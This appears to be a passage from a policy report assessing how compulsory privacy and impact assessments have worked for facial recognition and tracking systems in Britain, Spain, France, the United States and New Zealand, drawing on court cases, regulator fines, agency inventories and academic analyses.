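The most demanding part of the judgment concerned equality assessments. The Equality Act 2010 requires British public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. South Wales Police had completed an "initial" equality assessment in April 2017 and never carried out another. The force had not checked whether the software wrongly matched women or people from ethnic minorities more often than others.

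The force offered several defences, and the court accepted none of them:

- An officer had reviewed 290 alerts, of which 208 were false, and found that 98.5% of the false ones involved people classed as "white north European". The court replied that this revealed nothing about bias without knowing who had walked past, and the force had deleted that information to protect people's privacy.
- The software's manufacturer said that it had trained the product on a wide range of faces, but would not disclose the details. The court found this commercially understandable but said that the force could not delegate its duty to a supplier.
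- An officer checked each match before anyone acted on it. The court pointed out that people also make mistakes when identifying strangers.
- The deployments were part of a trial. The court thought that this made it, if anything, more important to gather the information.

The first of these defences exposes a real conflict. Immediate deletion is one of the best protections a passer-by has, but it removes the evidence needed to check that the system treats groups equally. A force that wants to keep immediate deletion has to test the software separately, on volunteers whose details it knows.

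The Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had not done all it reasonably could to find out whether the software was biased. It did not find that the software was biased, but said it hoped every force intending to use the technology would do all it reasonably could to check. South Wales Police paid no fine, and the court's *Order, R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* (2020) left each side to pay its own costs. The judgment came more than three years after the first deployment.

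### Britain after Bridges

In response, the College of Policing, which sets professional standards for the police in England and Wales, published the missing rules in March 2022 as national guidance on who could go on a watchlist and where forces could use the cameras. That summer, police filmed volunteers for tests by the National Physical Laboratory, the sort of check the court had found missing.

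After these repairs, British police forces greatly expanded their use of live facial recognition. The Metropolitan Police now scans about six times as many faces in a year as South Wales Police did in the whole period that *Bridges* covered.

The Metropolitan Police won the next major case in 2026. Shaun Thompson, a community worker whom its system had wrongly flagged in 2024, and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, had challenged its policy in the High Court. They argued, much as Bridges had, that officers still had too much choice about where to put the cameras. The two cases together suggest that a force can fix the defect found in *Bridges* with better paperwork. Officers can no longer add people to a watchlist simply because they are "of interest", which is a real improvement, but it does not limit the number of people a force scans.

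The court's hope about bias has been only partly met. Tests showed that the Essex software and the software for searching the national police database performed differently for different groups, but police were already using both by then.

No British statute deals specifically with police use of live facial recognition. Forces rely on their general powers, data protection, human rights and equality law, and the policies they have written since *Bridges*. In December 2025 the Home Office opened a consultation on a dedicated legal framework, asking which uses should need higher-level approval and whether a new body should oversee them. In January 2026, before the consultation closed, the government announced that the number of facial recognition vans available to forces would rise from 10 to 50. Any resulting law will therefore apply to a much larger system than the one the court examined in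 2020.

### A supermarket and eight airports in Spain

Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, has punished two large operators partly for their assessments. The first was Mercadona, the country's biggest supermarket chain. In July 2020 it began using facial recognition at the entrances of dozens of shops to detect people whom courts had banned from them. The cameras scanned every customer, including children. The AEPD found Mercadona's DPIA incomplete because it had not properly considered the risks to employees, who passed the same cameras. Mercadona abandoned the system and paid about €2.5 million in July 2021, mostly for scanning faces without a valid legal basis and only a small part for the DPIA.

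The second operator was Aena, which runs Spain's main airports and is 51% state-owned. In 2019 it began trials that let passengers go through security and board by showing their faces instead of their documents. More than 62,000 people registered for the trials, according to Biometric Update's *Spanish airport operator Aena fined $11M over biometric boarding program*. The system identified each passenger by searching a central database of everyone who had registered.

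By January 2020 Aena had acknowledged that the projects involved high-risk processing. The Spanish Eye's *Spain suspends biometric processing inside all major airports* (2025) reports that Aena consulted the AEPD twice during the trial phase but failed to correct the shortcomings identified. The system eventually reached eight airports, including Madrid and Barcelona.

In November 2025 the AEPD fined Aena €10,043,002. The entry in Spain's official gazette, BOE (2026), lists only one infringement, a breach of the duty to carry out a DPIA under Article 35 of the GDPR. The law firm CMS describes the fine as the largest in Spain to date, slightly above the €10 million that Google had to pay for other breaches.

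Aena had written DPIAs, so some reports that it had carried out no assessment at all are misleading. But the AEPD found that the DPIAs did not show that the system was necessary or proportionate. The company had not shown why it needed passengers' biometric data when QR codes, digital boarding passes or document scanners might have shortened the queues with less intrusion. The AEPD also objected to the central database, which exposed everyone's data to a single leak and gave passengers less control than they might otherwise have had.

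Aena (2025) answered that it had completed the assessments before each programme began, that passengers had volunteered and that no data had leaked. It called the duty "formal" and said it would challenge the fine in court.

Aena has a reasonable case that its penalty was too large. Its passengers could choose to show their documents instead, while the shoppers at Mercadona and the pedestrians in Cardiff had no such choice. But Aena's failure to compare facial recognition with other methods mattered, because if a QR code would have worked as well, Aena had no good reason to store tens of thousands of people's faces. The RFID Framework did not require this comparison as a separate step, so an assessment like Aena's might have passed under it.

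The AEPD's timing is harder to defend. Aena suspended the programme in June 2024, about 17 months before the fine, so the facial recognition had already been off for more than a year when the AEPD ordered Aena to stop processing biometric data. A few weeks before the suspension, on 23 May 2024, the European Data Protection Board had adopted an opinion on facial recognition at airports at the request of the French authority (*Dictamen 11/2024, sobre el uso del reconocimiento facial* (2024)). The dates suggest that the opinion influenced Aena's decision, though the company may have had other reasons.

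The order still prevents Aena from restarting the system until it has completed a DPIA that complies with Article 35. For this one operator, the assessment now works much like a permit. Aena has said it wants to restart as soon as possible, so its next assessment will have consequences for the company.

It may also find the question of necessity somewhat easier. On 3 December 2026 the AEPD published new guidance on using biometrics to control who enters a building or site (AEPD (2026)). According to El Derecho's *La AEPD publica una nueva guía sobre el tratamiento de datos biométricos* (2026), a biometric system is no longer unnecessary just because a card or code exists. The operator must check and document whether a less intrusive method would be equally effective. This is a fairer test, since almost any biometric system has some alternative, but it gives more weight to the operator's own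 claims about effectiveness. An airport could argue that a QR code is not equally effective because its biometric gates save a few seconds per passenger.

### Objections before launch

In October 2026, the AEPD acted at a much earlier stage, warning two town councils about plans to add AI to their video surveillance before either had started processing data. One project included detecting or recognising faces. The other would have let staff search for people by clothing, hair, sex or age group, even starting from a photograph. AEPD (2026) told the councils that a technology's availability does not justify using it, and that they needed a specific purpose and an analysis of necessity and proportionality.

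The second warning is especially useful because the AI Act's strictest rules barely apply to software that tracks people by their clothes. The AEPD could address such software under ordinary data protection law, at a point when the council could still change what it was buying.

A warning is weaker than a ban, however, and either council could still go ahead with a revised project. The AEPD described the warnings as part of its preventive work and did not say they resulted from a DPIA the councils had sent in. The warnings are good evidence that an authority can intervene before launch, but weaker evidence that assessments prompt it to.

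Operators also formally consult data protection authorities in advance under Article 36 of the GDPR. One such consultation concerned biometrics at a public facility that the AEPD accepted was essential for public security. In its published reply, the AEPD wrote that not every public facility automatically justifies the technology. The operator had to justify the need in its DPIA. The AEPD therefore asked before launch whether the technology was needed, the question that Aena failed to answer. But Aena had consulted the AEPD twice and the trials continued, so consultation is not enough if the operator can carry on without fixing the faults.

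### How good and bad assessments stay out of sight

A successful assessment may leave no public record. If a data protection officer persuades a shopping centre to drop facial recognition at the planning stage, there will be no fine, no judgment and probably no press release, since the company has little reason to announce that it once considered scanning its customers. An authority that talks an operator out of a plan in a private meeting may not publish anything either.

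Outsiders who ask for the documents often cannot get them. In 2022 the Spanish group Fundación Éticas asked Aena for its assessment and its correspondence with the AEPD. A decision by Spain's transparency council, the Consejo de Transparencia y Buen Gobierno (2023), records that Aena refused that July on commercial and secrecy grounds. The council's *Resolución reclamación art. 24 LTAIBG* (2023) records that Aena rejected another person's request two months later because the assessment was still being prepared. The trials had begun in 2019. The two answers may have concerned different versions of the assessment, but neither applicant could check whether they did.

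Fundación Éticas and an anonymous individual complained to the AEPD. Even after the fine, the AEPD refused a request for the file. In its *Resolución sobre solicitud de acceso a la información pública*, it accepted Aena's argument that the documents described security measures and weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. It also said that it had never issued or commissioned a report or study on the system, although Aena had consulted it twice. The AEPD considered its published decision sufficient for the public. That decision gives the AEPD's reasons, but readers cannot compare them with Aena's assessment.

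Secrecy also hides bad practice. French police had used BriefCam, software that searches recorded video and can recognise faces, since 2015. The public learned of this only in November 2023, from the investigative news site Disclose, which reported that the interior ministry had neither carried out an impact assessment nor notified the CNIL. The CNIL then inspected the police's use of the software, and in December 2024 it gave the ministry formal notice to comply with the law. For most of that period, the CNIL did not know the assessment was missing, because the ministry had no assessment to send it. The police also used the software in criminal investigations, where the people affected are least likely to find out how they were identified.

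### Timing, quality and sanctions

| Operator | First use | Decision | People scanned or registered | Fault in the assessment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skellefteå school | Autumn 2018 | August 2019 | 22 students | No DPIA, risk rated too low | Fine of about €20,000 |
| South Wales Police | May 2017 | August 2020 | About 500,000 faces | Wrong conclusion about the law | Use found unlawful, no fine |
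| Mercadona | July 2020 | July 2021 | All customers in dozens of shops | Risks to employees left out | About €2.5 million for several breaches |
| Aena | 2019 | November 2025 | More than 62,000 passengers in the trials | Necessity not shown | Fine of €10,043,002 and suspension |

The time between first use and a decision ranged from less than a year to about six years, and Aena and the Swedish school had stopped using their systems before the rulings. Courts and authorities can make later operators more careful, but they cannot give people who were already scanned the protection that an assessment before launch was supposed to provide. In the French schools and the Spanish towns, the authorities knew about the plans early enough to object.

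The Swedish board assumed that the consent it had obtained was valid, the Welsh force that its use was lawful, and Aena that its system was necessary. Each built its assessment on the answer that suited its project, so a longer form or a better risk table would not have corrected most of these assessments. The clothing chain's rating of the risk from strangers with readers had the same weakness, but the law now lets an outsider overrule the operator.

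The penalties bear little relation to the number of people affected. South Wales Police scanned more faces than any other operator with a known figure and paid nothing, while Aena was fined more than €10 million over a voluntary scheme. The harms differed, as did the powers of the courts and authorities, so identical penalties would make no sense. But a police force looking at this record would have more reason to fear losing permission to use its cameras than a fine. The fine against Aena could make companies compare their systems with simpler alternatives before buying them, but it is too recent, and still too open to challenge, to show whether they will.

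These cases don't show what share of European assessments are bad. They became public because a campaigner sued, an organisation complained, journalists investigated or an authority acted, which seldom happens when an assessment is careful and the system causes no trouble. Failures are therefore overrepresented. The sample may also miss the worst operators, who install cameras without telling anyone, so their customers don't know there is anything to complain about.

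## What have compulsory assessments achieved outside Europe?

Compulsory assessments in the United States have helped improve some identification and tracking systems but have rarely stopped one, and an agency can start using a system before finishing the assessment. The closest match to Europe's RFID assessment is a pair of American government projects from the 2000s. One department's assessment was a page and a half long and the other's was more than 40 pages, although the same law applied to both. Seattle later gave the final decision to its elected council. New Zealand now requires organisations to show that a biometric system is proportionate before they use it. That requirement followed a supermarket trial that measured whether facial recognition worked.

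### Radio tags in passports and border forms

The E-Government Act of 2002 requires US federal agencies to carry out a privacy impact assessment before they develop or buy technology that handles identifiable personal information. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies for the president, told agencies to identify threats to privacy, discuss alternatives and record what they had changed as a result. They also had to publish the assessment if practicable. *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies* (Bamberger and Mulligan, 2008) compares how two departments followed these instructions when they chose RFID.

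The State Department wanted to put an RFID chip in American passports to store the holder's printed details and a digital photograph. Its published privacy assessment had seven paragraphs and did not mention RFID. Since January 2003, officials had been discussing "skimming", in which a stranger reads the chip without the holder's knowledge. They did not order tests of it until February 2005, several months after the assessment.

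That month the department proposed to leave the data unencrypted because the chip held only what was already printed in the passport. But a stranger could read the chip without opening the passport, even while it was in the holder's pocket. Even learning that the holder was American could help an attacker choose a victim.

The proposal drew heavy criticism. In the final rule, the department added shielding material to the cover, a code that locked the chip to unauthorised readers, and encryption of the radio signal. These measures gave passport holders real protection, about a year later than planned, but they resulted more from the public argument over the rule than from the assessment. The department never examined whether passports needed a radio chip.

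The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) planned to use similar technology in US-VISIT, a programme for recording foreign visitors' arrivals and departures. It would put a passive tag in the form that visitors carried, so that readers at land borders could register them as they left. The tag held only a number, which linked to the visitor's record in a database.

DHS published two assessments of US-VISIT, eight and 33 pages long. They described how data flowed and who could see it, and listed each threat beside the planned safeguard. The department's privacy officer also met privacy and immigration groups, and some of their concerns influenced later assessments and the project's design.

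In February 2007 DHS abandoned the tags, mainly because a tag could not prove that the person leaving the country was the one who had entered. Tests had also found the readers unreliable. Bamberger and Mulligan believe that the assessment "greatly facilitated" the scrutiny that led to this decision. They may be right, but Congress's auditors had pointed out the same failure a month earlier, and a system that invaded privacy but worked would have been harder to cancel. US-VISIT is still the best candidate for an RFID project that an assessment helped to change, and Europe has no equivalent on record.

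### Why one department took the law more seriously

Bamberger and Mulligan attribute much of the difference to DHS's privacy officer, Nuala O'Connor Kelly. DHS was the first federal department that Congress required to have such an officer. Kelly reported directly to the department's head, Tom Ridge, and had his support. She also insisted on reporting to Congress without letting the department or the White House edit her reports, so she could threaten colleagues with outside attention if they ignored her. At the State Department, privacy was one of many duties of the assistant secretary for administration, a post that was vacant for more than a year from 2005.

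The expertise of the privacy staff also mattered. Kelly hired lawyers, technologists and people who had managed privacy in business, and placed privacy staff inside individual programmes, including US-VISIT, where they could raise problems while engineers were still choosing the equipment. In many other agencies, privacy work had grown out of the offices that handled records requests, whose staff were used to checking compliance with rules.

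Finally, Kelly set up a committee of outside specialists that met every quarter and questioned officials about their projects. Most members came from business and universities rather than campaign groups, which made their criticism harder to dismiss. Officials tend to prepare for objections when they expect questions from people whose views they don't know.

The State Department's other assessments were also short. Most were one or two pages long, compared with 25 to 35 pages at some other agencies such as DHS, according to Senate testimony by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group (CDT (2008)). Length is a crude measure of quality, but the passport assessment's seven paragraphs were too few to cover the threats, alternatives and safeguards for a national passport.

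However, according to official figures for 2006, DHS as a whole lacked a complete and current assessment for 76% of the systems that needed one, compared with 63% at the Department of Defense. US-VISIT may therefore show what a department can do for a prominent project rather than what it usually does. Bamberger and Mulligan also relied partly on an interview with Kelly, and they describe their conclusions as preliminary.

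They warned that the arrangement was fragile. After Kelly resigned, the post stayed empty for ten months, and her successor had less experience of privacy policy. A new head of department moved some of the privacy office's authority to a central policy office, although the law on assessments had not changed.

### Seattle's council has the final say

Both departments could approve their own projects, but Seattle's 2017 Surveillance Ordinance requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technologies they already use or plan to buy. For each one, the department writes a surveillance impact report covering the policies for the technology's use, the data it will collect and the staff who will operate it. Government Technology reports that a 2018 amendment added a review by seven outsiders, most of whom represent marginalised communities.

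This permit system includes an assessment, and residents can read the report and comment before the council votes. It resembles what critics of the RFID Framework wanted when they objected that operators approved their own systems.

The reviews started slowly. By September 2019 the council had approved only two technologies, the transport department's traffic cameras and number-plate readers, according to a progress report by the City of Seattle. In February 2023, more than five years after the ordinance, the council unanimously approved six technologies that the police were already using. Oron (2023) reported in *Seattle Has Ignored Concerns Over SPD Use of Surveillance Technologies* that residents complained of weak oversight. A council's decision is harder when officers already depend on a tool than when it is still a proposal.

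The City of Seattle's *Adopted Surveillance Impact Report Register* sorts the older technologies into five groups, and the council approved the reports for all five. The council does not seem to have refused any technologies outright, and there is no obvious public count of how many it changed before approval. The lack of refusals could mean that the council approves whatever it receives, or that departments drop or revise weak proposals before a vote. The register can't show which explanation is right because it lists only adopted reports and omits anything a department withdrew.

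In 2024 the mayor, Bruce Harrell, cited gun violence and a shortage of officers in support of a plan for police cameras. He said that the city had received more than 1,000 comments, but did not say how many were in favour. The outside working group described the comments on the technologies as "overwhelmingly negative", The Urbanist reported. The council adopted the report that October. People who comment on such plans are not a representative sample, so the council was entitled to weigh their views against the case for reducing violence.

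The council did attach conditions, allowing the police to keep footage for up to 30 days and requiring an evaluation of the pilot's results, according to the Seattle City Council's *Council approves pair of public safety technology bills* (2025). The police chose to limit local storage to five days unless an investigation needed the footage. These limits are useful, and the evaluation gives the council a reason to revisit its decision, which the RFID Framework never required anyone to do.

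The council reviews a technology only if the city's privacy office first decides that it counts as surveillance. The office received 105 requests for review in the second quarter of 2026, according to the City of Seattle's *Surveillance Technology Determination Report* (2026). One technology needed a new impact report, and another 13 came under an existing report or an exemption. Most of the rest were probably ordinary office software, but if the office wrongly classes a surveillance technology as ordinary, it never reaches the council.

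AI makes that classification harder. Young, Katell and Krafft studied the ordinance in *Municipal surveillance regulation and algorithmic accountability* (2019) and found cases in which city employees did not realise that a technology under review relied on algorithms or machine learning. The council could approve such a technology after reading about its cameras, users and retention period, without learning how often the software made mistakes or whom it misidentified. The researchers wanted legal definitions that distinguished between kinds of information system, and risk assessments that disclosed the algorithms involved.

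### Federal rules for high-impact AI

On 3 April 2025 OMB issued new rules for federal agencies' own use of AI in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Executive Office of the President, 2025). It requires an impact assessment before an agency deploys "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. It presumes that several kinds of identification and tracking are high-impact, including biometric identification by law enforcement, tracking a person's physical location, and comparing people in public places with a database.

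In the assessment, the agency must:

- compare the expected benefit with the way it already does the work
- explain why the data and the model suit the purpose
- document possible effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, and how it will reduce them
- set out the costs and a schedule for reassessment
- include comments from a reviewer inside the agency who did not help to develop the system
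- have a named official sign to accept the risk.

The agency must also test the system before deployment under conditions that reflect its real use, train its operators, monitor the results and, where appropriate, give people a way to appeal. The requirements for testing and for comparison with older methods go further than those for the EU's fundamental rights impact assessment.

The rules have several exceptions, though. Officials can decide in writing that a system presumed to be high-impact is not. The agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement if meeting it would increase risk or create an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations. Limited pilots and national security systems are exempt. The agency must publish summaries of its exemptions and waivers, as far as other law and policy allow, but it does not have to publish the assessment.

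Agencies had 365 days to document that they met the requirements, after which they had to stop using any high-impact system that did not. This penalty is tougher than most European operators face, but each agency has to enforce it on itself.

### Mobile Fortify

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of DHS, began using a phone app called Mobile Fortify on 20 May 2025, 47 days after OMB issued the memorandum. An officer photographs someone's face, and the app sends the picture to Customs and Border Protection (CBP), also part of DHS, whose software looks for matches in government records. If it finds none, the officer can scan the person's fingerprints with the phone's camera.

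The public learned of ICE's facial recognition app on 26 June 2025 from leaked emails that the news site 404 Media published. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people* summarises a DHS document released later under a freedom of information request. ICE does not let people decline the scan. It keeps photographs for 15 years, including those that match nobody, and officers can scan citizens as well as foreigners. WIRED reported in February 2026 that officers had used the app 100,000 times.

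Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) reported that agents had used the app on American protesters as well as suspected undocumented immigrants, and that the databases it searches hold more than 1.2 billion face images. False alerts become more common as a watchlist grows, so a search on this scale needed careful testing first.

DHS did not dispute that the app was high-impact. Yet in January 2026, eight months after the launch, its *AI Use Case Inventory* listed the pre-deployment testing, impact assessment and independent review as "in-progress". ICE was also still working on monitoring, a fail-safe and an appeal process. In the entry for potential impacts, ICE wrote that it would identify them during the assessment. It also said it had not trained, tested or evaluated the matching software, which belonged to CBP and came from NEC.

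ICE could argue that it had until 3 April 2026 to comply. That defence is reasonable for a system that was already running when the rules appeared, since an agency needs time to assess its old systems, but it is much weaker for an app launched seven weeks afterwards. The memorandum requires testing and assessment before deployment, and officers had scanned thousands of people by the time ICE listed either as under way.

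The older duty under the E-Government Act did not fill the gap. In a letter to ICE, a coalition led by the privacy group EPIC (2025) cited a screening document in which DHS stated that the app needed a privacy impact assessment. Privacy officers at ICE and CBP had decided that "existing privacy documentation is sufficient". They relied partly on an assessment of an enforcement database. Describing a database does not explain what happens when an officer uses a phone to search it for a face on the street. EPIC opposes the app, but its evidence here comes from DHS's own documents.

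The same department had produced the praised assessments of US-VISIT. WIRED reported that DHS approved Mobile Fortify after dismantling its central privacy reviews and removing department-wide limits on facial recognition. This fits Bamberger and Mulligan's explanation well, because the E-Government Act was still in force but the people and structures that had made officials take it seriously had lost their power. Immigration enforcement had also become a much higher political priority, so the weaker privacy office probably isn't the whole reason.

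### After the April deadline

DHS published an updated inventory in July 2026, more than three months after the deadline. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that DHS had filled in most of the safeguards for its high-impact systems. The rules therefore seem to have produced some work, or at least some records of it. Public reporting does not make clear whether ICE finished its assessment of Mobile Fortify by April, or whether the findings changed how officers use the app.

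Other entries show how an agency can exempt its own systems. ICE moved a number-plate tool that had been operating since September 2025 back to "pilot" status and deleted its safeguard entries, all of which had been marked "in-progress". CBP decided that a mobile identity app for travellers was no longer high-impact, gave no reason, and deleted the safeguards it had previously listed. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reported that in January DHS had already classed 46 systems as presumed high-impact but "determined not" to be, compared with 51 that it accepted as high-impact. Some of these decisions may be sound, since an address-lookup tool affects people less directly than a face match, but the agency that wants to use the system also decides how much weight its output carries.

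Some results were more encouraging. ICE retired a tool called Hurricane Score, which it had used since 2019 to rate how likely immigrants were to abscond. ICE gave no reason. The deadline may have contributed, but a researcher at the Brookings Institution guessed that the tool had not been much help. The airport security agency reclassified one of its screening tools as high-impact.

*ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) reported in June 2026 that ICE also planned to give potentially more than a thousand agencies a face-scanning app for checking immigration status. It was unclear how local officers would be trained or how anyone could challenge a wrong match. An assessment of how trained federal officers use an app would be of little help in judging its use by a small-town police department.

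Outside reviewers reached different conclusions about the inventory because they asked different questions. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found in February 2026 that the inventory contained the required information, according to *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (EconoTimes, 2026). *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) argued that DHS and ICE had failed to meet even minimal standards of transparency. Both can be right, since an agency can fill in every box with "in-progress" before it has finished the assessment.

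In October 2026 DHS added a provision to its AI policy that lets its chief AI officer waive any requirement in the policy, including its bans on particular uses, according to Wilkinson (2026), in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*. OMB's memorandum still limits waivers of its own requirements, but the same official now controls both the exceptions and much of the compliance.

Unlike Europe's closed police registers, the inventory let anyone read, in ICE's own words, that the agency was using a face-scanning app, Mobile Fortify, before it had finished studying the consequences. The disclosure did not stop officers from using the app, but it gave senators, campaigners and reporters something specific to challenge.

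### The New Zealand supermarket trial

Foodstuffs North Island, a supermarket group, was more careful. New Zealand's Privacy Commissioner, Michael Webster, wanted evidence that facial recognition would reduce crime in shops before the company adopted it widely. From February to September 2024, the company used it in 25 supermarkets and compared the results with those of other shops without it.

The cameras scanned everyone who came in and compared their faces with a watchlist of people who had been involved in serious incidents, such as assaults. Each shop kept its own watchlist, which left out children. Two trained staff members had to agree on a match before anyone acted on it, and the system deleted almost all other images within a minute.

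The commissioner published the results of his inquiry in June 2025:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Faces scanned, including repeat visits | 225,972,004 |
| Alerts | 1,742 |
| Alerts that staff confirmed as matches | 1,208 |
| Estimated reduction in serious harmful behaviour | 16% |

Staff did not confirm 534 of the alerts, or about 31%. Some of those may have been correct matches that staff could not verify in time, so 31% is not a precise error rate, but it does show why the human check mattered. The check also failed in April 2024, when staff wrongly treated a Māori woman shopping in Rotorua as a known thief, which the company put down to human error.

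The 16% figure is better evidence than the fall in crime during the Croydon pilot, because the comparison shops help rule out a general change in crime. It is still an estimate from one company over several months, and some offenders may have gone to other shops. Someone must also decide whether a reduction of that size justifies scanning so many innocent customers. Webster concluded that the safeguards had reduced the high level of intrusion to an acceptable one, and that the trial complied with the Privacy Act. He remained concerned about accuracy and possible bias, particularly for Māori and Pacific people, and wanted improvements before any wider use.

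### The code that followed

The trial took place before New Zealand had specific rules for biometrics. The Biometric Processing Privacy Code 2025 has applied to new systems since 3 November 2025, and organisations that were already using biometrics had until 3 August 2026 to comply. The code covers businesses as well as public bodies.

Before collecting biometric information, an organisation must have reasonable grounds to believe that the system will be effective, that no less intrusive method would work as well, and that the processing is proportionate. It must weigh the benefits against the risk to privacy and consider the cultural effects on Māori. If the benefit goes mainly to the organisation itself, it must substantially outweigh the risk. A shop that wanted face scans to speed up its checkouts would therefore need a much stronger case than one trying to prevent assaults.

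An organisation that does not yet know whether its system works can run a limited trial to find out, as long as it meets the other requirements. Nobody can prove in advance that cameras will reduce violence in a particular shop, and a company required to be certain may simply say that it is. The RFID Framework offered no such way to test whether a system worked.

The organisation still makes the judgement and can start without the commissioner's approval. It is too early to tell how honestly companies will apply the test, because the deadline for existing systems passed only in August 2026.

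### Who decides, and what if they ignore the duty?

| Rules | Who decides whether to go ahead | What the public can see | If the operator ignores the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-Government Act | The agency | The assessment, if publication is practicable | No set penalty, and no court challenge to an assessment by early 2008 |
| Seattle's ordinance | The elected council | The impact report, before the vote | The technology lacks the approval it needs, and a court can order the city to comply |
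| M-25-21 | An official at the agency | An inventory, with summaries of waivers and exemptions | The agency must stop using the system |
| New Zealand's code | The organisation | Notices about the system, but not necessarily the assessment | The commissioner can order changes, and a tribunal can award damages |

Seattle has the most independent decision-maker, yet its council seems to have approved everything put to a vote. Councillors answer to voters who want less crime, so they may accept more surveillance than a privacy regulator would. The federal memorandum prescribes the most severe consequence, but ICE kept scanning faces while its assessment was unfinished, and the official who could have stopped it worked for the same department.

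New Zealand's code is the only one of the four that applies to ordinary supermarkets, which the EU exempts from its fundamental rights impact assessment. If a shop wrongly accuses a customer, the customer can complain to the commissioner, who can then examine whether the shop had good grounds for using the system at all.

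## What would a compulsory assessment need in order to prevent harm?

A compulsory assessment is most likely to prevent harm if someone outside the operator's organisation has to approve the riskiest systems before launch. That reviewer would need the test results, enough staff and the power to refuse. Some critics think this would delay useful tools, and some campaigners would rather ban the riskiest systems. Hardly anyone has measured whether assessments reduce harm, so the evidence cannot settle the argument.

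Suppose a European city has 500 street cameras, which it installed to manage traffic and deter crime. It now wants to add software that follows a person from one camera to the next by clothing, hair and build. Staff would use it to look for lost children and trace people after robberies. The city could switch the software on within weeks, and nobody in the street would notice.

### How good are the assessments that exist?

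Many of the 45 studies that Iwaya and colleagues reviewed describe benefits. Practitioners said an assessment makes project staff justify the data they collect, reveals design faults while they are still cheap to fix, and gives regulators something to check.

The same research describes some assessments that organisations wrote after they had settled the design, and others that they completed and then "put on a shelf". Some assessors studied the risks to their own organisation instead of the risks to the public. Others treated employees as a low priority, as Mercadona did, or forgot to consider what would happen if the police obtained the data. One practitioner described tension with clients who wanted the final wording to hide the main problems from critics.

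These accounts show how assessments fail but not how often. Most come from case studies and expert opinion, and Iwaya and colleagues found that many of the studies did not properly explain how the researchers had collected or analysed their data. The studies contradict one another on whether assessments work and whether they should be compulsory. The most representative survey in the review got replies from 17 of the EU's 27 data protection authorities, but it mainly collected their opinions.

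Newer work has added more legal analysis than measurement. Moniz (2026), in *DPIAs' role in fundamental rights governance*, argues that a DPIA turns an operator into something like a judge, who must settle conflicts between fundamental rights. Pasqualone, in *Impact Assessments and the Protection of Fundamental Rights*, uses recent decisions by the Italian data protection authority to present the DPIA as a substantive tool rather than a compliance exercise. The two views are compatible, since the city would first decide whether catching robbers justifies tracking shoppers, and an authority could later overrule it.

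An authority could produce better evidence itself by fully reviewing a random sample of assessments before the systems launch. A year later, it could compare those systems with the ones it had let launch without reading their assessments.

### Can the law make operators regulate themselves?

Binns describes the compulsory DPIA as "meta-regulation" in *Openness for Privacy* (2015) and *Data protection impact assessments* (2017). The state makes each organisation work out its own rules and then holds the organisation to them, rather than prescribing every safeguard. Some food and workplace safety laws work this way, requiring a factory to identify its hazards and plan how to control them. The argument for meta-regulation is that the city and its supplier know more about the tracking software than a regulator does, and that detailed rules for one product would soon be out of date.

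Binns judged the compulsory assessments in the GDPR, which was still a draft in 2015, against a review of similar schemes in other industries. Those schemes had helped overall, though results varied. They worked better when regulators could challenge what organisations reported, outsiders could contest it too, and firm rules on outcomes still applied. Binns tentatively concluded that the GDPR's scheme could succeed, but was unsure whether authorities could scrutinise assessments properly. There was also a risk that organisations would be less careful once they had a completed assessment to protect them.

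Kaminski and Malgieri (2021), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments Under the GDPR*, also see the DPIA as a form of cooperation between the state and private organisations. They want operators to use it to explain an algorithm at several levels, so that it helps individuals as well as regulators. For example, if the city's software mistook a woman for a robber, she could use the city's record of known errors to challenge the match.

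Selbst (2021), in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, is less hopeful about cooperation. An assessment has two goals: to make developers deal with harm early, and to leave a record lawmakers can learn from. Selbst expects companies to undermine the first goal because they want to profit and avoid liability, and because the law has to leave them some discretion. Early assessment would then improve systems only in organisations that already feel an obligation to society. The second goal is easier to achieve, since lawmakers can learn something even from incomplete records.

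The American passport and border projects support Selbst's first point, because two departments under the same law produced very different assessments. The second point depends on who can read the records. The public learned very little from Aena's assessments, because Aena and the Spanish authority both refused to release them.

A related criticism is that following a procedure does not limit what an operator may do. Quelle argues in *Privacy, Proceduralism and Self-Regulation in Data Protection Law* that data protection law relies heavily on procedures and tends to avoid substantive limits. The fine against Aena partly answers this criticism because it enforced the requirement of necessity, which is a substantive limit, but it came too late to protect most of the passengers.

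### Public notices, on the model of environmental law

In *Regulating Mass Surveillance as Privacy Pollution*, Froomkin (2015) compares mass surveillance to a factory's smoke. The operator benefits, while passers-by are harmed and may not even notice. Froomkin proposes a "privacy impact notice" that public bodies and companies would have to publish before monitoring people on a large scale. They could be sued if the notice was incomplete.

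Many activities would need no notice, including journalism, small-scale filming and monitoring with meaningful consent. Devices with an obvious off switch that the person monitored controls would also be exempt. A shop's tags might qualify for this exemption if customers could easily disable them, but facial recognition would not. Other operators could avoid a full notice by reducing the harm, for instance by keeping only totals and deleting individual records. A city-wide camera network would be a "red flag" even if no single camera recorded much.

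American environmental law works in a similar way. Froomkin reports that perhaps one in a hundred of the projects agencies examine needs a full impact statement. Many developers avoid having to produce a statement by promising to limit the damage, but nobody systematically checks whether they keep their promises. Froomkin therefore wanted operators to report afterwards on what their systems had done.

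Publicity has stopped some tracking systems. The American clothing retailer Nordstrom tracked shoppers through their phones and stopped within days of the story becoming public. In 2013, after a local newspaper revealed that Seattle's police had a wireless network of 160 access points that could track phones, the police announced they were switching it off. They had already spent a $2.6 million federal grant, which gave them a reason to want the network back. Chicago designed its street sensors not to record individual phones, and there was no outcry.

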